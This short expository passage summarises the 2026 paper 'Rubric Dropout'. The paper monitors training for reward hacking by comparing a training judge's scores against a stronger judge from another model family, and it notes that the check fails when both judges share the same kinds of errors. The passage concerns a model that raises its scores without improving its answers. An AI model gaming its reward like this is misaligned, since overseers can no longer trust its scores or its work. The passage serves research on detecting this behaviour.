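*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for such faults during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. If the training judge's scores pull ahead of the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to raise its scores without improving its answers. The check works only for faults that the judges don't share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but that both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions.
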